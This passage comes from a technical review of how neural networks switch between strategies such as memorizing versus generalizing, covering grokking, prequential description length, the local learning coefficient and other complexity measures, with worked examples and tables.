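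The existing runs are poorly suited to such a test because every turn away from ridge regression happened in the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was steadily increasing. The learning rate was 4.6 times as high at step 14,700 as at step 3,180, so equal numbers of steps did not represent equal amounts of training.

The step with the lowest loss on new tasks is also an imprecise marker of the switch. It jumps from 3,300 at D = 46 to 9,200 at D = 64, and the lowest point of a nearly flat curve can move a long way when the curve changes slightly. The step at which the predictions are halfway between the two strategies would be closer to what the theory calls a crossover. Carroll and colleagues used one random starting point for each D, and using several would show how much the timing varies by chance.

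### Later studies

Later work has reproduced the temporary phase of generalization more often than it has reproduced the LLC measurements. Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Gibson and colleagues estimated an LLC, so their results confirm the behaviour but not this explanation of it.

Elliott and colleagues did track the LLC, in a network that learned to reach cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the others. The network first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went directly to the cheese. At each change, the regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose. The order agrees with the theory, and the steps are clearer than in the regression networks, but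 these predictions were also qualitative.

A result from Turnbull and Simon makes a ridge phase weaker evidence for an LLC trade-off. They trained networks with fixed random features on the regression tasks. The error on new tasks fell between 100,000 and a million training samples, then rose again after about 10 million. When training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, the squared loss is a convex quadratic, so there is no separate ridge minimum with a lower LLC that could delay the switch to memorized tasks. The temporary phase still occurs in these networks.

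In another run, Turnbull and Simon used just four tasks, each with three weights, chosen so that the tasks averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. The network generalized to new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorized the four after a billion samples. In the transformer experiments, D = 4 would count as low diversity, and training at low diversity went straight to the memorizing solution. A random-feature network is a much more limited learner than a transformer, so the two may generalize for different reasons. To tell these reasons apart in transformers, researchers could estimate the LLC for task sets of equal size but different arrangement, and check whether the LLC and the time of the switch change together.

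## Does description length predict which features a network uses?

To predict when their transformers should switch strategies, Carroll and colleagues would have needed the complexity of both solutions and a rule for converting training steps into examples. Marty and colleagues avoided both problems in an image classification task. They trained separate networks, each to use a single feature such as a digit's colour or shape, and measured the complexity of each strategy in bits. They then varied the number of training images directly.

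### Counting the bits in a model

The minimum description length principle selects the model that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, illustrate it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same images. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

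In a two-part code, Alice first sends the parameters of a trained network and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions:

total bits = bits for the parameters + sum of −log₂ p(label | image).

A more complex model is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the labels than its parameters take up. This is difficult to achieve with neural networks because their parameters take up so many bits. Without any model, the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, take 199,000 bits. A network for this task takes more than 8.6 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, so it would never be worth sending.

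Prequential coding sends the labels without sending the network's parameters. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice encodes the first few labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train on those labels, so their networks stay identical, and Alice encodes the next labels using the improved predictions. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and the trained network. Blier and Ollivier used this code to send the MNIST labels in only 4,100 bits.

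We can estimate how many of the bits describe the network by subtracting the number that the labels would take if Bob already had the final network. The table shows an invented learning curve for a network that learns to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9).

| Images | Loss before training on them (bits per label) | Bits sent | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 80 |
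| 101–200 | 0.70 | 70 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 0.45 | 90 | 50 |
| 401–800 | 0.30 | 120 | 40 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.22 | 176 | 16 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 0.20 | 320 | 0 |
| Total | | 876 | 236 |

Encoding the labels with the final network still takes 0.20 bits per label, or 640 bits for all 3,200. The other 236 bits are the estimated description length of the network. On a graph of loss against the number of images, they are the area between the learning curve and the final loss. By this measure, a strategy is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

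The 236 bits are an estimate, because Alice's message encoded only labels and no part of it contains the network alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the method subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. The same paper constructs an explicit code for a trained network. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the length of this code, although the two usually ranked data sets similarly.

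Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify the estimate in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They consider how many bits it takes to pick out the trained parameters from those that the same procedure would produce if the images had other labels. They prove that the prequential estimate is, on average, at least this number of bits if the network fits its training labels closely and many different sets of labels would lead to the same parameters. The proof does not cover networks that fit poorly, or networks that memorize so thoroughly that the parameters reveal the labels.

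The model's share of the description length also depends on which final loss is subtracted. Suppose a network memorizes 1,000 random yes-or-no labels. It never predicts the next label better than chance, so Alice sends about 1,000 bits. Yang and colleagues subtract the final loss on the training labels, which is close to zero, so they would assign all 1,000 bits to the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the loss on new data, which stays at about 1 bit per label, so the model's share is close to zero. Marty and colleagues also use the loss on unseen images, so their estimates measure what a network has learned about a feature and leave out memorized labels.

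### Digits, colours and watermarks

According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks sometimes prefer a feature that is easy to read from an untrained network to a harder one that predicts the label better. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) used description length to measure how easy features are to extract from text. Marty and colleagues then used it to predict the amount of data at which a network should change features. They applied the earlier crossover calculation, in which each strategy has a straight line that starts at its description length in bits and whose slope is its loss per label.

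The test used coloured images of handwritten digits, labelled high if the digit is at least 5 and low otherwise. The experimenters could randomly flip a chosen share of the labels. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, images labelled low are green and those labelled high are red; in the second, the colours are reversed. Some versions of the task also add a watermark, a pattern of 32 binary pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of random patterns, so a network that has memorized them can identify the environment from the watermark.

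In scenario A, there are no watermarks or flipped labels, and 75% of the images come from one environment. A network that uses only colour can be right 75% of the time, so its loss is at least 0.81 bits per label. The digit's shape determines the label exactly, so a network that uses shape can approach a loss of zero. Shape is harder to learn, so a network should use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many.

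In Scenario B, the environments are equally common, so colour is useless by itself. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that uses shape can reach at most 85% accuracy, and its loss is at least 0.61 bits. Each environment has 50 watermarks. A network that has memorized all 100 can work out which colour rule applies and read the label from the colour, including the flipped labels. This strategy has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but can fail in a new environment. The theory predicts that networks will use shape at intermediate n and switch to the watermarks at larger n.

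### Measuring the cost of each strategy

To measure the complexity of using shape, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features across the images, so that only shape could help. They trained new networks on larger and larger subsets and calculated the area above the final loss, as in the table. They did the same for the other features. They took the slope of each line from the network's loss on held-out images with the original mixture of features.

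They also included networks that had not finished learning a feature. After 100 images, a network may recognize only a few rough outlines, so it is less accurate but takes fewer bits to describe. Including these networks can change the prediction considerably. Suppose the colour strategy takes 10 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.81 bits per label. The fully trained shape network in the table takes 236 bits and has a loss of 0.20, so its line crosses the colour line at 226/0.61, or about 370 images. The network trained on only the first 100 images takes 30 bits and has a loss of 0.70, so its line crosses at 20/0.11, or about 180 images, and the theory predicts the switch there.

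When partly trained networks are included, the calculation can be read as a comparison of cumulative losses. If a shape network has the same loss on the shuffled and the original images, its shortest total description at n images equals the prequential code length of the first n labels. Networks should therefore switch to shape when the total loss of a shape-only learner, summed from the first image, falls below that of a colour-only learner.

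In the example, the shape-only learner predicts better from image 101 on but needs about 80 more images to make up for its poor start. The same lag appeared with the two models of Oscar Wilde's novel.

### How well did the predictions match?

Marty and colleagues trained new networks for each number of images, using the original mixture of features. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained until it stopped improving. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. They counted a switch where the drop for one feature overtook the drop for another.

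The results matched the predictions in both scenarios. In scenario A, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. In scenario B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate n, and at larger n networks relied on the watermarks instead.

The researchers also varied the tasks. Networks stopped using colour with fewer images when the colour feature was noisier, and stopped using shape sooner when the labels were noisier. Larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch to watermarks because there was more to memorize. Across all these variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and the predictions were also close to the observed numbers of images.

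This result is stronger than a good fit with adjustable constants, because all the description lengths came from separate networks in which the features never competed. Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, fitted three constants to the behaviour they were explaining. But the correlation combines both scenarios, so part of it could reflect a general difference in scale between them.

The result is also weaker evidence for the role of program length than the term "description length" suggests. The description lengths were measured on networks with the same architecture and training method as the networks whose behaviour they predict. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* found that, for other networks, an explicit code was several times shorter than the prequential estimate. If the same is true of a shape network, a theory based on the shorter code would predict earlier switches than those observed.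 The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the prequential estimates from learning each feature separately predict which feature a network will use when several are available.

It is also unclear why the running totals matter. Prequential coding includes the errors a network would make after training on fewer images. In ordinary training, each network lowered its error by training repeatedly on all n images, with no penalty for those earlier errors.

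The trained networks switched features more gradually than the theory predicts. The shortest description switches completely from one feature to the other, but the networks used both around the switching point. Marty and colleagues attribute this to hybrid strategies, which they had left out of the candidates. A network can learn part of a complex feature and still benefit from the simple one. They expect the problem to be worse in realistic tasks, where many features are partly predictive and hard to separate.

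### Dataset size is not training time

Every network in the study was trained on a fixed number of images until it stopped improving, so the results compare different networks and do not show one network changing its strategy. Applying them to transience requires assuming that a network early in training resembles one trained fully on less data.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, followed single runs on a two-class version of coloured digits. The networks learned colour quickly at the start, and shape became dominant only later. The description-length account would predict this order, but Li and colleagues explain it as a competition between training examples that push the parameters towards colour and others that push them towards shape. In their experiments, smaller training batches reduced the reliance on colour,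 although batch size changes neither the images nor the program needed to recognize a digit. A prequential description length could still account for this, because it depends on the training procedure.

Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour. This result is consistent with both accounts, since noise probably makes shape harder to learn than colour.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a third explanation, which does not compare complexities. On this account, once a network classifies most images correctly by a shortcut, those images have little further effect on its parameters, so training then depends mainly on the few images that contradict the shortcut. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need switching times within single runs and predictions made from separately measured complexities.

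### Occam's razor inside the context window

Prequential coding also describes what a transformer does within one context, while its parameters stay fixed. A network trained to predict the next item assigns each item a probability based on the items before it. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) shows that the sum of the network's losses on these predictions is exactly a prequential code length. The network's parameters replace the training procedure that Alice and Bob share, and its internal activations hold the model it has fitted to the context so far. To lower the loss, the network must predict well from few examples, which usually requires fitting simple models to short contexts.

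They tested this by comparing a network trained to predict new labels with a control trained to predict labels it had already seen in the context. Both networks had to compress the context into a short list of numbers, so the control could not just look up the answer. The two did equally well on new examples when the context was long, but the network trained on new labels did better when it was short, especially on harder tasks. Given 15 noisy points, the control fitted polynomials of needlessly high degree.

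This advantage does not necessarily extend to unfamiliar tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, examples from the code-breaking game Mastermind. It predicted the answers worse than a baseline that used only each answer's frequency. A small transformer trained on the game did much better.

Later studies tested the choice between hypotheses directly. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from two kinds of Markov chain, one where the next symbol depends on the previous symbol and one where it depends on the previous three. The longer-memory chains can reproduce everything the shorter-memory chains do, so they never fit a sequence worse. Yet on new sequences, the transformers' predictions matched those based on counts of adjacent pairs when the chain had short memory, and those based on counts of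 four symbols in a row when it had long memory.

Schwarz's penalty explains the preference for pairs. With three possible symbols, a short-memory chain has 6 free probabilities and a long-memory chain has 54. For a context of 300 symbols, the long-memory chain's penalty is larger by ½ × 48 × log 300, or about 137 nats. If both chains fit almost equally well, the short-memory chain is therefore preferred. If the longer memory improves the fit, a long enough context reverses the preference.

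Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, used tasks with exactly known posterior odds. In one task, the context lists examples of a rule that maps each number from 0 to 15 to a number in the same range. The rule is either a shift, which adds a fixed amount and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. There are 16 shifts and about 2 × 10^13 mappings. The first example has a probability of 1/16 under both hypotheses. If the next two examples fit the same shift, their outputs are certain if the rule is a shift, but have probabilities of only 1/15 and 1/14 if it is an arbitrary mapping. Three examples therefore favour a shift by 210 to 1 (15 × 14).

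A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came fairly close to the exact answer, with an average error of 0.12 bits in the uncertainty of its predictions. When Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every context, the same kind of network failed, with an error of 1.28 bits. Because the context explained the symbols, a Bayesian would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

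The network had no such difficulty with rules that swap items in pairs, which it could recognize without arithmetic. Its ability to choose the simpler hypothesis therefore depends on whether it can compute the pattern that distinguishes the hypotheses.

### Two kinds of selection

A transformer chooses between hypotheses within a context using evidence from that context, while its parameters stay fixed. When it changes strategy during training, the evidence comes from the training data and the parameters change. A transformer can therefore compare hypotheses correctly in every context even if gradient descent does nothing like Bayesian selection. Correct comparison minimizes average next-token loss, so any training method that reaches the minimum will produce it.

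The source of the prior is also different. Within a context, the prior comes from how often each kind of task occurred in training. When Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on chains with a three-symbol memory, it no longer matched pair counts on short-memory sequences. It had no general preference for simple hypotheses to apply to unfamiliar data. During training, any preference has to come from the network's architecture, starting parameters and training method.

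Next-token loss does not explain why training on D tasks should favour the generalizing predictor, even temporarily. The loss measures the bits needed to encode the contexts but not those needed to describe the network's parameters. The memorizing predictor stores its table of tasks in those parameters, so the loss leaves the table out and this predictor has the shortest average code. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize that a complete description must include the learning procedure, and they rely on training over many different tasks to prevent the network from memorizing a few.

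Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state this division explicitly: training has to account for the complexity of the predictor, and the context accounts for the complexity of the particular sequence. They trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time and another on coins with every possible bias. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the memorizing predictor for two urns in the first case and the generalizing predictor in the second. Over 256 tosses of the 20% and 80% coins, the first network used 2.293 fewer bits than the second, and the calculated difference was 2.290.

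A harder task shows what happens when a network has not fully learned the more complex solution. Each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden states that change independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs is new in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor that models the pairs has an excess loss of 0.038 bits per symbol, while a simpler predictor that ignores them has 0.124. Two-layer transformers performed close to the simpler predictor, with losses of 0.134 and 0.143. Eight-layer transformers, which also trained on more sequences, reached 0.040. All of them had the same evidence in the context, so the difference came from what the networks could represent and what they had learned in training.

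## Why do networks also switch from memorizing to a rule?

In the crossovers described so far, the network eventually adopts the more complex strategy because that strategy predicts the training data better. In grokking, a simpler strategy replaces a more complex one. The network first memorizes part of an arithmetic table and only much later learns the rule behind it. According to the compression account, this switch happens because a stored table grows with every training example, while a rule stays the same length however many examples it covers.

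### The cost of a table and the cost of a rule

One example is addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and writing down one answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits. If a network trains on 30% of the pairs, writing down the 3,831 answers takes about 26,100 bits.

Storing these answers in a table compresses nothing. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, a lookup table removes all uncertainty about the labels but takes up as many bits as the labels did. A rule saves bits only if its description is shorter than the table. If the rule takes 5,000 bits, a figure chosen for illustration, it is shorter once there are more than about 733 examples (5,000/6.82), or 6% of all pairs. At 30% of the pairs, it is shorter by about 21,100 bits.

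*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule that transformers learn for this task. The network represents the two numbers a and b as rotations and combines them. It then scores each possible answer c by adding cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few whole numbers k. Every term equals 1 at the correct answer. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 with k = 1 but −0.61 with k = 40, so a few values of k can single out the correct answer. The calculation is the same for any number of training pairs.

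A network that memorizes can also exploit the symmetry a + b = b + a by storing one answer for both orders. For a random 30% of the pairs, this reduces the table to about 3,260 answers, or 22,200 bits. The crossover rises only slightly, from 733 examples to about 755.

### Why the penalty alone gives no delay

These numbers explain why the rule should win in the end, but not why the network memorizes first. When both solutions fit the training answers perfectly, the loss gap is zero and only the complexity penalty distinguishes them. With 3,831 examples, the penalty favours the rule by 21,100 bits from the first step of training, so an ideal Bayesian learner with this prior would adopt the rule immediately.

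On task mixtures, the hierarchical model produces a delay by treating training steps as a slowly growing amount of evidence. A network that has memorized 3,831 answers must have taken in all of them, so the same approach can't explain its delay by saying that it has effectively seen fewer than 733 examples, for which a table is shorter. In one run by Varma and colleagues, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the test loss only started to fall around step 3,500. Every step used the whole training set, so the network received no new data in between.

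### Lower-order terms

One reply is that the leading free-energy formula omits terms that could matter. As in the earlier example of two regions with equal loss, a constant term could give the memorizing region lower free energy than the rule until there are enough examples. This could explain why networks trained on very few examples never grok, but not why a network switches within a single run, because the number of examples stays the same throughout.

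In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) let n grow with training, a step they call heuristic. They built a simplified learner with a p × p grid of weights, where p is the modulus and each weight links one frequency of the first number to one frequency of the second. Its training objective adds a penalty proportional to log n for every non-zero weight. They use half the number of non-zero weights as a proxy for the learning coefficient. For p = 97, this proxy falls from about 4,700 (p²/2) to about 49 (p/2) when only the weights linking equal frequencies remain non-zero.

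This is weak evidence about neural networks. The drop follows from a penalty that Zhang and colleagues put into the objective, and they state that they did not derive the learner from how gradient descent trains a transformer. They also acknowledge that the true coefficient can be much smaller than half the number of weights, and that the matching-frequencies account fits addition and subtraction better than multiplication and division.

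A more basic problem is that, with a fixed error, their crossover calculation predicts the wrong order for grokking. They assume that the rule has a leftover error ε per example, since two perfect solutions would never cross over. With their proxy, the rule's disadvantage in fit is then nε and its advantage in simplicity is ½(p² − p) log n. Because n grows faster than log n, a fixed ε means that the rule leads almost from the start and the memorized table overtakes it later, whereas in grokking memorization comes first. With ε = 0.01 and p = 97, the switch to memorizing comes at about 7.4 million examples. The rule can win permanently only if ε shrinks to zero during training, and the timing then depends on how quickly the network learns the rule.

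### Weight decay and the critical dataset size

Another reply relies on weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. In Bayesian terms, it roughly corresponds to a prior that favours small parameters. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay can move a network away from a memorizing solution even after training accuracy has reached 100%.

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The training loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others, but larger logits usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a solution efficient if it produces large logits with small parameters. They argue that if the rule is more efficient than the memorized table, strengthening the rule and weakening the table lowers the total of loss and penalty.

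Efficiency here corresponds to description length in the calculation above. Memorizing becomes less efficient with each additional example, while the rule stays equally efficient, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equal. Varma and colleagues checked this with networks that used only one of the solutions. They produced pure memorizers by training on random labels. They produced networks that used only the rule by training on large datasets and keeping the networks in which the trigonometric calculation accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. For logits of a given size, the memorizers needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, and the other networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting point.

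Greater efficiency alone did not produce a delay. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues combined two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every pair and one correct only on the training pairs, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each.

| Table that is correct on every pair | Result |
|---|---|
| More efficient, slower to strengthen | Delayed generalization |
| More efficient, equally fast | Test loss falls together with training loss |
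| Less efficient, slower to strengthen | No generalization |

The preference for the rule therefore comes from weight decay, and the delay comes from a difference in learning speed that Varma and colleagues assume. They leave open why the rule develops more slowly in real networks.

The theory also predicts that networks can switch back from the rule to memorizing, which makes the preference easier to test separately from learning speed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they followed the rule, then continued training them on only a small subset of the pairs. They tried seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten networks for each size. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. These networks had already learned the rule, so a difference in learning speed cannot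 explain why they stopped following it.

The dataset size at which networks went back from the rule to memorizing did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay penalizes both solutions more but doesn't change which one needs smaller parameters. Ungrokking also fits a description-length account, in which the memorized table is shorter than the rule for small datasets.

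However, the critical size depends on where training starts. Networks that started from the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas one that started from random parameters reached that level with about 2,000. A Bayesian posterior depends on the data and the prior, but not on a starting point. Randomly started networks also ended with a higher training loss than those that started from the rule, which suggests that they had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

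Near the critical dataset size, a network can stay between memorizing and using the rule for a long time. Of 200 randomly started networks with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with a clear but incomplete improvement in test accuracy. Another network, with 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% test accuracy for about 10 million passes through its data before it reached 100%. Its data and weight decay did not change during that time.

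Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without it, as both Miller and colleagues and Varma and colleagues acknowledge. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a built-in bias with a similar effect, but they did not test this.

The strength of weight decay affects the delay between memorizing and generalizing. According to Google PAIR's interactive explanation of grokking, networks with too little weight decay stay stuck at memorizing, and those with more generalize late. With still more, training and test loss fall together, and with too much, networks learn nothing.

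### Does complexity fall when a network groks?

If compression explains grokking, a network's complexity should rise while it memorizes and fall when it switches to the rule. DeMoss and colleagues tested this on all four arithmetic operations modulo 113. They trained networks on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division, with six random starting points.

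The file size of a trained network is a poor measure of complexity because most of the file is random detail left over from the starting parameters and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore made simpler versions of each network by rounding its parameters to a grid and replacing its weight matrices with approximations built from fewer independent patterns. Among the versions whose training loss stayed within 1 of the original's, they kept the one that the compression program bzip2 shrank to the smallest size.

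The compressed size rose while the networks memorized, peaked, and then fell as they generalized. Networks without weight decay or a similar constraint usually stayed large and never generalized. The rise and fall also appeared when DeMoss and colleagues allowed larger or smaller changes in the loss.

The result depends on the method of compression. Compressing the original parameters gave a nearly flat curve. Rounding alone gave sizes about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with ordinary weight decay. The networks behind the main result were also trained with an extra penalty on the number of independent patterns in their weights, a property that the compression exploits, so part of the fall is built into the training. Even the smallest compressed networks were too large to give a useful guarantee about test error, so the direction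 of the change is more informative than the number of bits.

Other measures show a similar fall. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) introduced the linear mapping number, which extends counting the regions where a network behaves linearly. According to *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026), this number tracks the compression during grokking on modular arithmetic, permutations and a logical operation, but the overall size of the parameters does not.

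Zhang and colleagues measured trained networks as well as their simplified learner. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, sorted each layer's weights into four equal-sized groups by value, and cut the resulting grids into 4 × 4 blocks. A block counts as simple if small random programs often produce it, and repeated blocks add little to the total complexity. This total dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize. Because the groups depend only on how the weights rank, shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor would not change the result. By the end of training, bypassing the attention components in layers 16 to 31 hardly affected accuracy. This evidence is more relevant to grokking than the proxy for the learning coefficient because it comes from a network trained by gradient descent.

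The local learning coefficient (LLC) behaves the same way in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, from 100 random starting points. The estimated LLC peaked and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased, although the estimates used only training data. The total curvature of the loss followed the LLC through the switch, but afterwards rose again while the LLC kept falling.

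All these measurements are consistent with the compression account, but they would look much the same if complexity had no influence on when the network switches, because replacing a long table with a short rule makes a network simpler whatever caused the replacement.

### Ranking the solutions and timing the switch

Another explanation of the delay is that networks move slowly between solutions. Miller and colleagues propose that, among parameter settings with low training error, complex ones are easy to reach from a typical starting point and simple ones are not. A network would therefore memorize first, and a preference for simplicity would move it towards the rule only gradually. This explains why a network can reach the less preferred solution first, but using the explanation to make predictions would require an independent measure of how hard each solution is to reach.

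Cullen and colleagues divide the problem in the same way. They use the LLC to rank the regions of parameter space with nearly zero training loss, and the optimization process to explain when the network moves from one to another. They explicitly do not equate training time with the number of examples.

To support the ranking, they derive LLC formulas for two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. For the memorizing solution, they assume that the hidden layer stays at its random starting values while the output weights fit the training answers. For the rule, they count the directions in which changing the weights changes the network's function. The table applies the formulas to their main experiment, where the modulus p is 53 and the number of hidden units K is 1,024.

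| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Rule, all 1,024 units distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Rule, 100 distinct units | 100(3p − 1)/2 | 7,900 |

If all units are distinct, the formulas rank the solutions in the wrong order, since the rule's LLC is about three times the upper bound for memorizing. Cullen and colleagues allow for a network that effectively uses fewer units. The rule's LLC would fall below that upper bound only if the rule used fewer than 344 distinct units, and it would be certain to fall below the memorizing solution's LLC only if the rule used at most 35. Cullen and colleagues did not count the distinct units in their trained networks. The LLC at the end of training rose in proportion to the network's width, so wider networks do not seem to settle on one small solution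 of fixed size.

The formulas also describe different models. The memorizing formula covers only the output weights, because its derivation holds the hidden layer fixed, while the formula for the rule covers both layers. The formulas therefore do not independently establish that the rule is simpler, and the main evidence for this is the measured fall in the LLC.

Cullen and colleagues also varied the learning rate. With higher learning rates, the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on unseen pairs was smaller over the run, and the LLC peaked at a lower value. They suggest that larger steps steer the network away from complex solutions, but larger steps might simply move it to the rule sooner. Either explanation needs some account of optimization, because the learning rate does not appear in the posterior for a given dataset and prior.

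Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy could predict the timing of the switch. The hypothesis, taken from the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions, was that the time between memorizing and grokking falls exponentially as the drop in free energy grows. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53 and estimated the LLC before and after the switch in the 168 that grokked.

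The fitted slope agreed with the hypothesis, according to Lakkapragada, but the drop in free energy explained little of the variation in timing. The slope's direction is also hard to interpret, because the paper subtracts the later free energy from the earlier one, which makes a decrease positive, but describes a decrease as negative. The analysis leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok, some of which might have done so with more training. In a second test on 60 small networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

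A weak relationship is not surprising, because in the Arrhenius law a reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between the two states rather than on the difference in energy between them. Diamond is less stable than graphite under everyday conditions, but it lasts because the barrier between them is high. Similarly, a network could keep memorizing for a long time even if switching to the rule would greatly lower its free energy. Lakkapragada did not measure any barriers and leaves a method for estimating them to future work.

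## Which measure of complexity should rank the strategies?

A network that groks addition switches from a memorized table of answers to a general rule, and whether the rule is simpler depends on the measure of complexity. The rule has a shorter description than the table, but it can be more complex under the local learning coefficient (LLC) formulas of Cullen and colleagues. The literature on neural networks uses at least six measures of complexity.

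| Measure | What it measures | What it depends on | How researchers estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed program size | Length of the code and stored data for a strategy | Programming language, libraries, compressor | Compress the files | Ignores what is easy for a network |
| Prequential code length | Bits spent on errors while learning | Architecture, training method, data | Area between the learning curve and the final loss | Needs data that isolate each strategy |
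| LLC | How fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerated loss shrinks | Architecture, data, the particular solution | Sample around trained parameters | Needs a trained network and careful sampling |
| Parameter norm | Size of the weights | Architecture, size of the outputs | Add up the squared weights | Can change when the function does not |
| Curvature | How sharply the loss bends at the solution | Architecture, data, choice of coordinates | Second derivatives of the loss | Can change when the function does not |
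| Parameter share | Fraction of random settings that give a function | Architecture, distribution of the random settings | Count functions in a random sample | Too small to estimate for most functions |

Program size is the only one of these measures that applies directly to an idealized predictor such as ridge regression. An LLC is defined for a particular setting of a network's parameters. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, this limited Carroll and colleagues to qualitative predictions.

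Prequential code length has the best record so far for predicting behaviour, based on the feature-switching experiments of Marty and colleagues. Their method would be harder to apply to mixtures of tasks. Ridge regression is easy to isolate, because a network that gets a new task with every sequence has no fixed set of tasks to memorize. Memorization is harder to isolate, because a network trained on 64 tasks may use ridge regression before it memorizes them, and its learning curve would then reflect both strategies.

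### Rescaling the weights

Norm and curvature need care because they can differ between weight settings that give identical predictions. In the network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, let the loss be (ab − 1)², so the best product is 1. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical predictions, but the sum of the squared weights is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. The total curvature, the sum of the second derivatives in a and b, equals 2(a² + b²) at these settings, so it rises from 4 to about 200. By both measures, the second setting looks about 50 times as complex, while the LLC is 1/2 in both cases.

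In a network of rectified linear units, multiplying any hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such rescaling can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) concludes that any definition of flatness needs care.

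Curvature can still be useful for comparing networks with the same architecture and similar training. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who used an additional "attack" data set to push a network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%. The error correlated closely with a robust measure of flatness. But curvature doesn't distinguish some minima that the LLC does. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their minimum, although their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6.

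One way to fix this measure is to use the smallest norm of any weight setting that computes the function, which is 2 in this example. Weight decay pushes a network towards such settings, so the norm makes more sense as a measure of complexity when training includes weight decay. The norm still depends on the size of the outputs, which is why Varma and colleagues compared solutions at a fixed logit size.

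### The share of random settings

A network's parameter-function map maps each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. If you draw settings at random, some fraction of the draws produce a given function. The negative logarithm of that fraction is a code length for the function.

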